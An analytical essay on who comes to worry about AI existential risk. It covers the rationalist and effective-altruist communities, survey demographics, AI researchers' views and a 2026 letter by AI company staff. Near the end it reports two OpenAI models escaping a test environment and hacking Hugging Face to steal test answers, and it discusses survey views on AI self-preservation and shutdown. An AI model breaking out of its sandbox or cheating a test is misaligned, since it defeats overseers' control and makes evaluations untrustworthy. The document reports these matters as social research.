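In the 1990s a group of futurists called the Extropians ran an email list where they discussed longer lives, space settlement and minds that run on computers. They belonged to a broader movement called transhumanism, whose followers want to use technology to extend human abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager. At first he wanted to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible, and in 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute to build it. Over the next few years he came to see such an AI as a mortal danger.

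Yudkowsky began writing essays for the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, many of them about common errors of reasoning, and moved to LessWrong in 2009. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction in which Harry thinks like a scientist. Readers could come for the essays on reasoning or the fan fiction and encounter the argument about AI later.

Effective altruism (EA) started separately in the late 2000s, when philosophers at Oxford, including Toby Ord and William MacAskill, urged people to give much more to charities that demonstrably helped the world's poorest. The two communities soon overlapped. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 39 percent of respondents had first heard of the movement on LessWrong. Some effective altruists reasoned that if saving one life is good, protecting everybody who might ever live must matter far more. This reasoning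 leads to *longtermism*, the view that effects on the very long-run future are the most important consideration, or a very important one, in deciding what to do. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had also come out of transhumanism, made the argument about AI risk at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credits EA with heavily influencing it.

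Donors then created jobs in the field by funding research posts and fellowships, and also paid for student groups and career advice. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which became the leading philanthropic backer of work on AI risk. In 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million to start a research centre on technology and security. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried started the Future Fund, which closed that November when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. He later went to prison for fraud.

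In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an invented student who takes this route. An undergraduate in computer science joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about the future of AI, decides to work on its risks, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. They say the path is close to one that real people have followed. A physicist who campaigned in 1947 risked losing a security clearance and with it a job, whereas by 2020 a graduate's worry about AI could lead to one.

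### Who answers the surveys

Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to the movement, runs a survey of effective altruists that has been repeated every year or two since 2014. In 2024, 2,078 people answered, down from more than 3,500 in 2022. The sample is self-selected, and many respondents came through an email list, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, or Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many rationalists read. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* explains that nobody has a full count of effective altruists to check the sample against, and that some groups are probably more likely than others to skip the survey. The survey team suspects that casual followers are especially likely to be missing.

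Rationalists have their own surveys. The 2024 LessWrong census drew only 279 people. The 2025 reader survey of the blog Astral Codex Ten drew 5,975, according to *ACX Survey Results 2025*. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, by the organiser of the LessWrong census, is a rare comparison with outsiders. It compares the blog's readers with respondents to a long-running national survey of American adults.

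| | EA survey, 2024 | LessWrong census, 2024 | Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | American adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 69% | 81% | 88% | 45% |
| White | 75% | 82% | 87% | 70% |
| Average age | 32 | 32 | 38 | 50 |
| Not religious | 80% (in 2022) | 89% | 77% | 27% |

These columns are only roughly comparable. The surveys word their questions differently, and many of the blog's readers live outside the United States. The organiser let an AI tool write most of the code for the comparison and advised readers to be suspicious of it. The American sample is 55 percent women, which suggests the figures are raw answers without the usual survey weights. But errors of that kind could hardly produce gaps as wide as those in sex and religion.

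Half of the blog's readers had a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14 percent of the Americans. Among effective altruists who named a university, almost 30 percent had attended one of the world's top 25. About 70 percent of effective altruists placed themselves on the left, 7 percent called themselves libertarian and fewer than 5 percent placed themselves on the right. On LessWrong, 28 percent of respondents were libertarian, and well over half worked or studied in computing.

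People in these communities therefore resembled one another in education, occupation and religious views, as the content-based account predicts. The network account predicts this too, because friends tend to resemble one another. Neither account easily explains why millions of other secular, left-leaning graduates who work with computers never joined.

Only a smaller interim EA survey was planned for 2025, and the membership may have changed since the last full one. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues) reports that 25 percent more people took part in the programmes of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, in 2025. More recent members already included more women than the early members did.

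### Longtermism and long odds

The most direct evidence that the content of the belief matters is a part of the 2024 survey in which about 1,850 respondents rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that around 70 percent put AI risk at or near the top, about the same share as for global health and poverty, which had been clearly ahead in 2015.

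Respondents also said how much they agreed with various ideas and attitudes. One was that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most in doing good. Another was comfort with supporting projects that will probably fail but would achieve a great deal if they worked. A third was *risk neutrality*, which here means judging a project only by its average result. A risk-neutral donor is indifferent between saving 100 lives for certain and a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000, even though the gamble usually saves nobody.

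People who agreed with these ideas tended to rate AI risk higher and global poverty lower. People who thought the movement should not defer to mainstream experts also rated AI risk higher. The links were moderate in size but fairly specific. Ratings of biosecurity had little to do with any of these ideas, although it covers engineered pandemics, which might also kill everybody. Perhaps ordinary caution is enough to make someone worry about pandemics, particularly after 2020, whereas in 2024 worrying about AI still took some willingness to follow an argument to a conclusion most experts did not share.

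The researchers also tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, student status and year of joining predicted the ratings. Women and non-binary respondents gave higher priority to climate change and mental health than men did, but Ballan describes such demographic effects as small compared with the effect of involvement in the movement.

The survey compares effective altruists who favour AI with those who favour malaria nets, so it cannot show how members differ from people who never joined. Most respondents are young, secular and highly educated, which means these traits vary less in the sample than in the population. The traits could strongly influence who joins effective altruism and still have almost no effect on what members think once they are in.

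The survey also measured beliefs and priorities at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Someone may have come to worry about AI because she was a longtermist, or accepted longtermism because people she met while working on AI talked about it. Between 2022 and 2024, agreement with longtermism fell very slightly while the priority given to AI risk rose, which suggests that longtermism did not drive the rise. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can be alarmed without accepting longtermism.

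When a reader raised this point, one of the researchers answered that people who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes. But the survey labelled that category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so somebody worried only about people alive today might well have chosen it. People who rated AI risk highly also tended to agree with the explicit statement about the long-term future, which is stronger evidence.

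### What engagement might mean

Self-reported engagement with EA was the best predictor of a high rating for AI risk. Moss and Schmiess found in an earlier survey wave that support for longtermist causes rose with engagement. In 2024, highly engaged people wanted 39 percent of resources to go to longtermist causes, compared with 30 percent among less engaged people.

This could reflect persuasion, since people who spend more time in the movement hear more arguments about AI, and some change their minds because the arguments are good. It could equally reflect selection, since someone worried about AI may need the movement's research groups, conferences and jobs, while someone who cares most about malaria can choose a charity online and donate every year without meeting another effective altruist. Less engaged respondents were indeed about twice as likely to say that giving money was their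 main way of doing good.

Social pressure is also plausible, but harder to detect. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, had them read memos by central figures, and then polled them. That is one critic's view of one event, but it shows how agreement could grow without anyone hearing new evidence. Sleegers and Moss (2023), in *EA Survey 2022*, found that people who favoured longtermist causes were more satisfied with the community. If people who disagree with the prevailing view are less satisfied, some will leave.

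Part of the pattern may come from the wording of the question. The description of the highest level of engagement gives as an example "working at an EA-aligned organization". Where donors fund many jobs on AI risk, more people who care about it can hold them and so count as highly engaged.

Following the same people over several years would help separate these explanations. The survey team has already done this for politics by linking answers given under the same email address or account. Of 228 traceable people who had placed themselves on the left in 2022, 61 chose the centre-left in 2024. Researchers could use the same method to check whether people who became more involved after 2022 rated AI highly before then or only afterwards.

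### The people who heard and stayed out

McAdam had the application forms of volunteers who stayed at home, and Thornton knew which peoples had refused the Ghost Dance. No survey of effective altruists includes people who read a page of 80,000 Hours and dismissed it. If 60 percent of those people were also longtermists, longtermism would have little to do with joining. That seems unlikely, but a survey of effective altruists alone can't rule it out.

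It also misses people who would have agreed with the movement but never heard of it. This was true of some non-joiners near Three Mile Island, and a movement that has favoured highly ranked universities must have missed many more.

Astral Codex Ten readers come closer to a useful comparison group, since most of them have probably met the argument about AI in a sympathetic setting. In the blog's survey, 43 percent were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, 22 percent were neutral and 35 percent were not very or not at all worried. These readers are educated, mostly secular and chose to read a writer who takes the danger seriously, yet more than half were not worried. Exposure to the argument and a similar background are evidently not enough to make people worry, let alone join.

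University groups could survey everyone who signs up at freshers' fairs and introductory talks about their values and friends, before the first meeting and again a year later. Most people who sign up for anything at a freshers' fair never come back, so the survey would cover both those who stayed and those who left. This would reproduce McAdam's design with better timing.

### Friends, blogs and career advice

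The surveys give the network account mixed support. In the 2024 EA survey, respondents had most often first heard of EA from a personal contact (18 percent), but 80,000 Hours (16 percent) and books, articles and blog posts (13 percent) were close behind. About a third of those who described the contact said it was a friend. Women were considerably more likely than men to have first heard of EA through a personal contact.

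Most effective altruists first came across the movement without knowing a member. Friends play an even smaller part in recruitment to LessWrong. In its 2024 census, 22 percent of respondents had found the site through the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, 17 percent through Scott Alexander's blog and 13 percent through a friend. Almost two-thirds had never attended a LessWrong meetup. By contrast, all of Lofland and Stark's converts had formed a bond with a believer. A person can become a rationalist alone, and arguments that spread in writing will attract people who like to read long arguments.

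Personal ties seem to matter more for deeper commitment. When the EA survey asked what had been important for getting involved, 61 percent of highly engaged people named personal contact with effective altruists, against 27 percent of the less engaged. This fits the distinction between becoming concerned, which can happen through reading a blog post, and becoming a member, which requires contact with other people. But the finding is partly circular, since anyone who helps to run an EA group gets to know effective altruists. How people first heard of EA is a fairer test, because that came before their engagement. Here the difference was much smaller, with 20 percent of the highly engaged having first heard of it through a personal contact, against 16 percent of the less engaged.

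Outreach played a large part in introducing people to EA. The survey team read about 1,200 descriptions of how people first heard of it and judged that 31 percent involved active outreach, such as an advertisement or a student group. Another 24 percent involved material that effective altruists had made but that the person found independently, and the remaining 45 percent involved neither.

Effective altruism began at Oxford, and its main organisations gave the most help to groups at highly ranked universities, hoping to reach students who might later have influence. Survey respondents named Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard most often. The survey team thinks outreach probably explains part of this. If so, the members' impressive degrees partly reflect where organisers recruited. Nobody knows how students at an ordinary provincial university would have responded to the same effort.

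Ahmed and colleagues have studied what keeps the community together after people join. They treat it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examined four of its activities: web forums and career advising, forecasting when powerful AI will arrive, safety research, and prize competitions. In their view, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a prize competition pays newcomers to work on the community's questions, experienced members judge the entries, and the winners gain a reputation among the people who later hire.

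Other writers have noticed the same closeness. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped the drawbacks of universities by building their own intellectual community, but perhaps lost some of the strengths too. *Mind the Gap!*, a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, finds only fragile connections between researchers on AI safety and researchers on AI ethics, who mostly study present-day harms such as discrimination. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. This is weak evidence, because one person coded only ten papers and there is no matching count for other AI research.

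This work supports a network explanation of how the belief persists and spreads. It is weaker evidence about who adopts the belief, because close-knit groups form around all kinds of shared interests. Ahmed and colleagues studied only this community and deliberately left out parallel ones, so their study cannot show whether the AI ethics community recruits differently.

### Had the joiners lost anything?

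The surveys contain very little evidence that people joined because of a loss, and respondents did not seem detached from society. In 2024 most effective altruists worked full-time, and another large group were students. Among Astral Codex Ten readers 5.3 percent were unemployed, against 5.1 percent of the American sample. The LessWrong figure was higher, at nearly 11 percent, but it is based on 29 people. About 44 percent of the blog's readers were married, slightly more than in the American sample, even though the readers were on average twelve years younger.

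Averages can hide individual hardship, and a graduate of a famous university may feel deprived compared with classmates even while doing well by any other standard. Some people may have taken up AI risk because academic careers had become scarce and the new field offered them importance, but no survey seems to have covered this. The crisis account seems most plausible as a claim about when in life people join. Half of the EA respondents had first become involved by the age of 24, when many people are leaving university and choosing what to do. Lofland and Stark would have called this a turning point, and someone who searches for career advice and finds 80,000 Hours is almost by definition at one. But nearly everyone goes through this stage, usually without losing anything.

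A general crisis does not explain the movement's history well either. Yudkowsky formed his views between 2000 and 2006, before the financial crash of 2008, although LessWrong opened in its aftermath. In 2020, when the pandemic began, respondents to the EA survey gave unusually high ratings to most causes, including climate change and mental health, and those ratings then fell. That looks like general alarm, though the movement was also unusually rich at the time. Concern about AI, however, rose steadily from the first surveys and kept rising after the pandemic, as the systems improved. It also survived the collapse of FTX, which deprived the movement of a major donor. But FTX failed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, so we cannot tell how the movement would have fared with less money and no new evidence.

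### A secular religion?

Some scholars think joiners are missing religion in their lives. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that popular writers on robotics such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil repeat a pattern from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which people feel alienated in a corrupt world, a perfect new one is about to replace it, and believers will receive new bodies to live in there. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong about a future AI that punishes people who did not help create it. She compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists.

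The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that people will soon create superhuman intelligence), cosmism (a close relative of Extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and Gebru trace the bundle to the eugenics movement, an argument that *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats. Torres describes the bundle as a new secular religion, invented by atheists who felt that their lives "lacked the meaning, purpose and hope provided by traditional religion".

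Geraci and Singler mainly describe resemblances between stories, which do not explain who will believe a story or why. Moynihan accepts some of these resemblances but does not think they discredit the fear. Torres makes a testable claim about motives, which is a version of the crisis account. If AI risk fills a gap left by religion, people who lost a faith should be unusually common among those who worry about it.

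People who have left their family's religion seem common in these communities. In the LessWrong census, 89 percent of respondents were atheists or agnostics, but 63 percent had grown up in families that believed in God. Even if every remaining believer came from such a family, about half of all respondents must have left their family's belief. However, more than half of those families were only "lukewarm", and drifting away from such a faith is rarely a crisis. Some people may also have given up religion after they found LessWrong, since its founding essays argue against it.

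Atheism could also matter for a simpler reason. People who think the mind is just the working of a brain have no obstacle to believing that a machine could think, perhaps better than they do, while those who believe intelligence requires a soul have good reason to dismiss the danger. The joiners' lack of religion may therefore help make the argument believable to them, whether or not they miss having a religion.

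Cryonics, freezing a body after death in the hope that future medicine can revive it, is the nearest thing the community has to an afterlife. In the LessWrong census, 5 percent of respondents had signed up, and the median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance of working. One would expect more sign-ups if members mainly wanted a replacement for heaven. But most of the others were considering it or wanted to sign up, so the idea clearly appeals to many of them, and they may just have been slow to arrange it.

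The writer Ozy Brennan replied to Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan points out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. Brennan sees nothing sinister in this, and says that if a community working together for a better world counts as a religion, then religion is fine. This answers the charge that the movement is dangerous, but more or less concedes that people find meaning in it. Members of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament presumably found meaning in marching too. People can find meaning in a movement without having joined because their lives lacked it.

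Brennan also thinks Torres treats separate beliefs as a package. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and people in these communities talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means following a strange line of argument only up to a point. The surveys largely support Brennan. Effective altruists fell into clusters that agreed or disagreed with longtermism, and many strongly rejected the idea that most of the future's value lies in digital minds. In the LessWrong census, 43 percent did not consider themselves effective altruists at all. Torres is right that some of the beliefs go together, as the ratings of AI risk showed, but many members evidently hold one or two and reject the rest.

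Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever either thinks about future generations. If so, the question is where people's forecasts come from, and loss of faith is only one possible source. The Astral Codex Ten survey asked readers about their religious background, present beliefs and opinion of AI risk. About 5,500 of them let the blog publish their answers, so anyone can check whether readers who left a religion are more worried about AI than those who never had one.

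## AI researchers, among whom some are alarmed and many are not

Surveys of effective altruists leave out the people who heard the argument about AI risk and rejected it. AI researchers make a better comparison. They have had similar technical training, read many of the same papers and watched the same systems improve, yet they disagree enormously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts two computer scientists. Roman Yampolskiy, who writes about AI safety, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. ("P(doom)" is slang for this probability.)

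Technical knowledge alone can't explain why some AI researchers are alarmed about existential risk and many are not. Their assumptions about what AI will become might, and so might their friends and employers. Comparing researchers only partly separates these influences, because those who differ in one of these ways usually differ in others too.

### What most researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. Conducted in October 2023, it covered 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. When asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59 percent of the pessimists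 gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good ones.

Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. In one version, which asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

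*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those answers with those of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the audience's median answer to a nearly identical question was between 40 and 60 percent. Part of the gap may come from changes in wording and two years of progress in AI, but people who attend such an event were probably already worried. In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders mentioned earlier, the median was 25 percent for a catastrophe before 2100.

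Researchers who doubt that AI will kill everyone may still worry about its other harms. More than half of Grace and colleagues' respondents thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents also broadly agreed that work on reducing the risks of AI should have higher priority. In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers, and a strong majority already thought safety research should be a priority. Because this view is so common, it does little to distinguish alarmed researchers from the rest.

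The survey also offers some evidence that new information changes specialists' forecasts. In 2016, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, and in 2023 it was 2047. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The forecast moved 13 years earlier in about a year, although researchers presumably knew more than the public about how such systems worked and might have been expected to react less. The excitement around them may have influenced them as well as the evidence.

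Something other than technical evidence also affects researchers' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. In all three surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected it significantly sooner than those with one from North America, although both groups published in the same venues. This difference is about timing, and someone can expect powerful AI soon without fearing it.

### Tools or agents

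Severin Field emailed 1,090 people to find out what was behind the disagreement, and 111 responded. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the project. Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements. The table gives average agreement with five of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

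| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
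| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who thought AIs would remain tools also tended to think that we could switch them off and that others exaggerate the risks. Those who expected AIs to want to preserve themselves tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these worldviews "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

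The division is less sharp than those names imply. Field based it on correlations between statements and counted any of 0.25 or more, which is fairly weak. Many respondents must have held parts of both views. For example, 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both.

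The safety researchers differed least from the others on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and much more on whether people could simply turn such a system off. An engineer who has only worked with programs that stop on command may find it obvious that people could, and nothing in an ordinary machine learning course would make her doubt it.

The safety column also contains very few people. Its averages are all sevenths, to two decimal places, so it probably covers only seven respondents.

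### Does ignorance explain the doubters?

Field found that many experts knew little of the literature on AI safety. One of its basic ideas is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that intelligent systems will tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any final goal. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of the term, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well.

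Respondents who knew AI safety terms better were usually more worried. Only 15 percent of those familiar with *scalable oversight*, research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers, who know these terms from their work, must also have made up a good part of the small group who knew them well.

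Field also ran an experiment that could have helped. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarising the worry that AI systems will pursue goals we didn't intend
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future
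- a news article from *Wired* about preventing the misuse of AI, which served as the control because it mentions neither extinction nor human-level AI

Respondents liked Russell's text best, but none of the texts clearly changed anyone's mind. Concern rose slightly, too little to distinguish from chance. One doubter objected that Aschenbrenner had extrapolated from a graph, saying "anyone with a scientific brain" knows you cannot do that.

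If doubters simply hadn't encountered the argument, reading it should have had more effect. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large shift. Reading a passage for five minutes may also be a poor substitute for knowing the literature.

### An hour's conversation

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, only 39 percent of them had heard of AI alignment. Gates explained two arguments and asked whether they seemed valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Field later based his nine statements on the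 objections in 42 of these interviews.

Five or six months afterwards, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. About half said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new in their work. This is much better than Field's result, though people may exaggerate when the person asking is the one who tried to persuade them. Gates had no control group either, so some might have changed their minds anyway.

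Gates then looked for traits that predicted sympathy with the two arguments. The clearest was working at a highly ranked university, with a rank correlation of 0.37 among the 67 people with usable data. Sympathetic researchers also tended to have a higher *h-index*, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work. Age made little difference, and neither did working in industry rather than at a university. Researchers who had heard of AI safety before were slightly more sympathetic.

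These results are evidence against the idea that only people on the margins of the field take the danger seriously, but they do not show why those at the top did. Better researchers may judge the arguments better, but groups concerned about AI risk have also put most of their effort into famous universities, so professors there are more likely to have a worried student or colleague. Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of those found are probably flukes. Gates most distrusted the comparison of subfields, in which people working on reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, seemed more sympathetic than people working on computer vision.

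Researchers' expectations about the future mattered most in whether they were alarmed. They rarely worried about very general, highly capable AI unless they believed it would eventually arrive, and those who expected it sooner were more interested in alignment research. Two researchers can agree completely about today's systems and still disagree about whether or when such AI will arrive, much as physicists in 1945 agreed that the atomic bomb worked but disagreed about what governments would do with it.

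The interviews also show that being concerned about AI risk is very different from joining a movement about it. None of the people who later did something new at work had said in the interview that they would be interested in doing alignment research. When Gates asked researchers what would persuade them to do it, they mostly wanted to know whether there were projects close to their existing work. Someone who has spent ten years on image recognition can find the argument convincing and still have no obvious way to contribute.

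Where researchers work might also affect how worried they are, but the evidence conflicts. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated. Gates found no difference in sympathy between the two groups. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers, the forerunner of Grace and colleagues' large one, those in industry were more worried than academics, and early-career researchers were more worried than senior ones.

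### The people who made it their job

Some researchers go on to work on AI risk full-time. In spring 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company reports that men outnumbered women by about nine to one among the alignment researchers and two to one among the effective altruists. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and most of the effective altruists were over 30.

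About 55 percent of the alignment researchers called themselves politically progressive to some extent, compared with 80 percent of the effective altruists. The two samples together included six conservatives. In a questionnaire on moral values, both groups scored low on tradition and high on compassion. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion than the alignment researchers, who scored higher on liberty, meaning individual freedom and resistance to government control. Overall, the alignment researchers seem to resemble both effective altruists and engineers.

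Both groups also scored higher than the general population on openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion and *neuroticism*, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as anxiety. AE Studio suggests that this sensitivity may help draw people to the cause, and a supporter of the crisis account might agree. But many of the effective altruists, who also scored high, work on malaria or animal welfare, so the trait can hardly explain an interest in AI. The right comparison would be with other young machine learning researchers, who may differ from the general population in the same ways. The leaders of alignment organisations were strikingly optimistic by temperament.

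AE Studio recruited nearly all its survey respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It could not have found many alignment researchers who came to the subject without those communities, so the survey cannot show how many joined through them. It does contain some evidence against simple conformity. Most of the alignment researchers did not expect human-level AI within five years but wrongly thought that their colleagues did. The effective altruists wrongly thought that their community regarded AI risk as its most promising cause. If respondents had merely copied what they took to be the group's opinion, their guesses about that opinion would have been right.

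The proportion of women may be rising. MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, replied to the survey that its applicants went from 4.6 men per woman for winter 2023–24 to 2.6 for summer 2024. Two later MATS analyses, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* and *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, cover the four cohorts up to summer 2026.

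| MATS cohort | Completed applications | Men | Women | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 878 | 377 | 126 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 1,454 | 597 | 228 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 1,296 | 484 | 205 | 2.4 |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 918 | 430 | 2.1 |

Only 54 to 62 percent of applicants have a recorded gender. The ratio was lower in summer 2024 than in cohort 7, so the change has not been steady, but the trend since then is clear. Men and women passed selection at similar rates, so the change is in who applies.

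MATS also asked 719 applicants to two earlier programmes which topics interested them. Men were most over-represented in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and women in AI governance. MATS suggests that this reflects the disciplines people come from, since about 80 percent of people in software engineering and physics are men and about 60 percent of those in the humanities are women. If nearly all the jobs in a field are for programmers, the people who fill them will mostly be men, whatever other people think about the danger. The nine-to-one ratio may therefore reflect the work available in 2024 more than who was afraid.

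### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of AI progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI progress. By the end of the first day 1,134 people had signed (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and a day later there were more than 1,200 signatories.

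The signers made a cautious request that did not mention extinction or ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause. By contrast, more than 60 percent of alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Some signers added comments, and their concerns varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", while others wrote about democratic oversight or cyberattacks. A signature is therefore evidence of worry about the speed of AI development, but only sometimes of a belief in existential risk.

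*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google and Meta are far larger than the other two, so a much smaller share of their staff signed, though most of their staff do not work on advanced AI. Some signers were not researchers, including recruiters, salespeople and a content producer. One researcher who signed, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September.

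The network account can explain the Anthropic figure, but so can self-selection, and the list of signatories doesn't show how much each contributed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other founders signed, and it is easier to sign when your boss and colleagues have. Anthropic was also founded by people who left OpenAI partly over safety, and it has attracted worried applicants ever since. As Parkin argued about teachers in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, some people choose a workplace because of what they already believe.

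The letter also came a week after OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports widespread alarm inside the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not sign the letter, said the breach was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

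But the signers' argument was older than the breach. In June Anthropic had argued in published research that its models already wrote most of its code and that the world had no tools for deliberately pacing this acceleration, which is nearly the wording of the letter. Several signers wrote that AI had surprised them for years. Stephanie Chan of Google said that after a decade in AI she still found it advancing faster than she predicted. Matthew Rahtz, also of Google, had spent three years measuring what AI systems can do and called the recent pace a shock. These people had seen the evidence up close before the public did, and it still alarmed them. Their experience at work probably helps explain why they agreed with the letter, and the breach probably helps explain why so many signed it that week.

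### Do they have something to gain?

Company leaders could benefit from fear of AI if it led to rules that suited them. A slowdown that bound every company would keep the leading ones ahead. These leaders also had reason to want a more predictable system, because in the two months before the letter the American government, with few published rules, had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay a release. Altman evidently knew how this might look, since he said that a slowdown must not feel like collusion or "regulatory capture", in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

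The leading AI companies have the most to lose from slowing down, because investors value them for their growth. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no company can risk slowing down alone. Each might prefer that they all slow down, but keep racing as long as the others race. This would explain why people who say they are alarmed keep building the systems, which might otherwise make them seem insincere. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward at all costs "absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), while his company kept competing.

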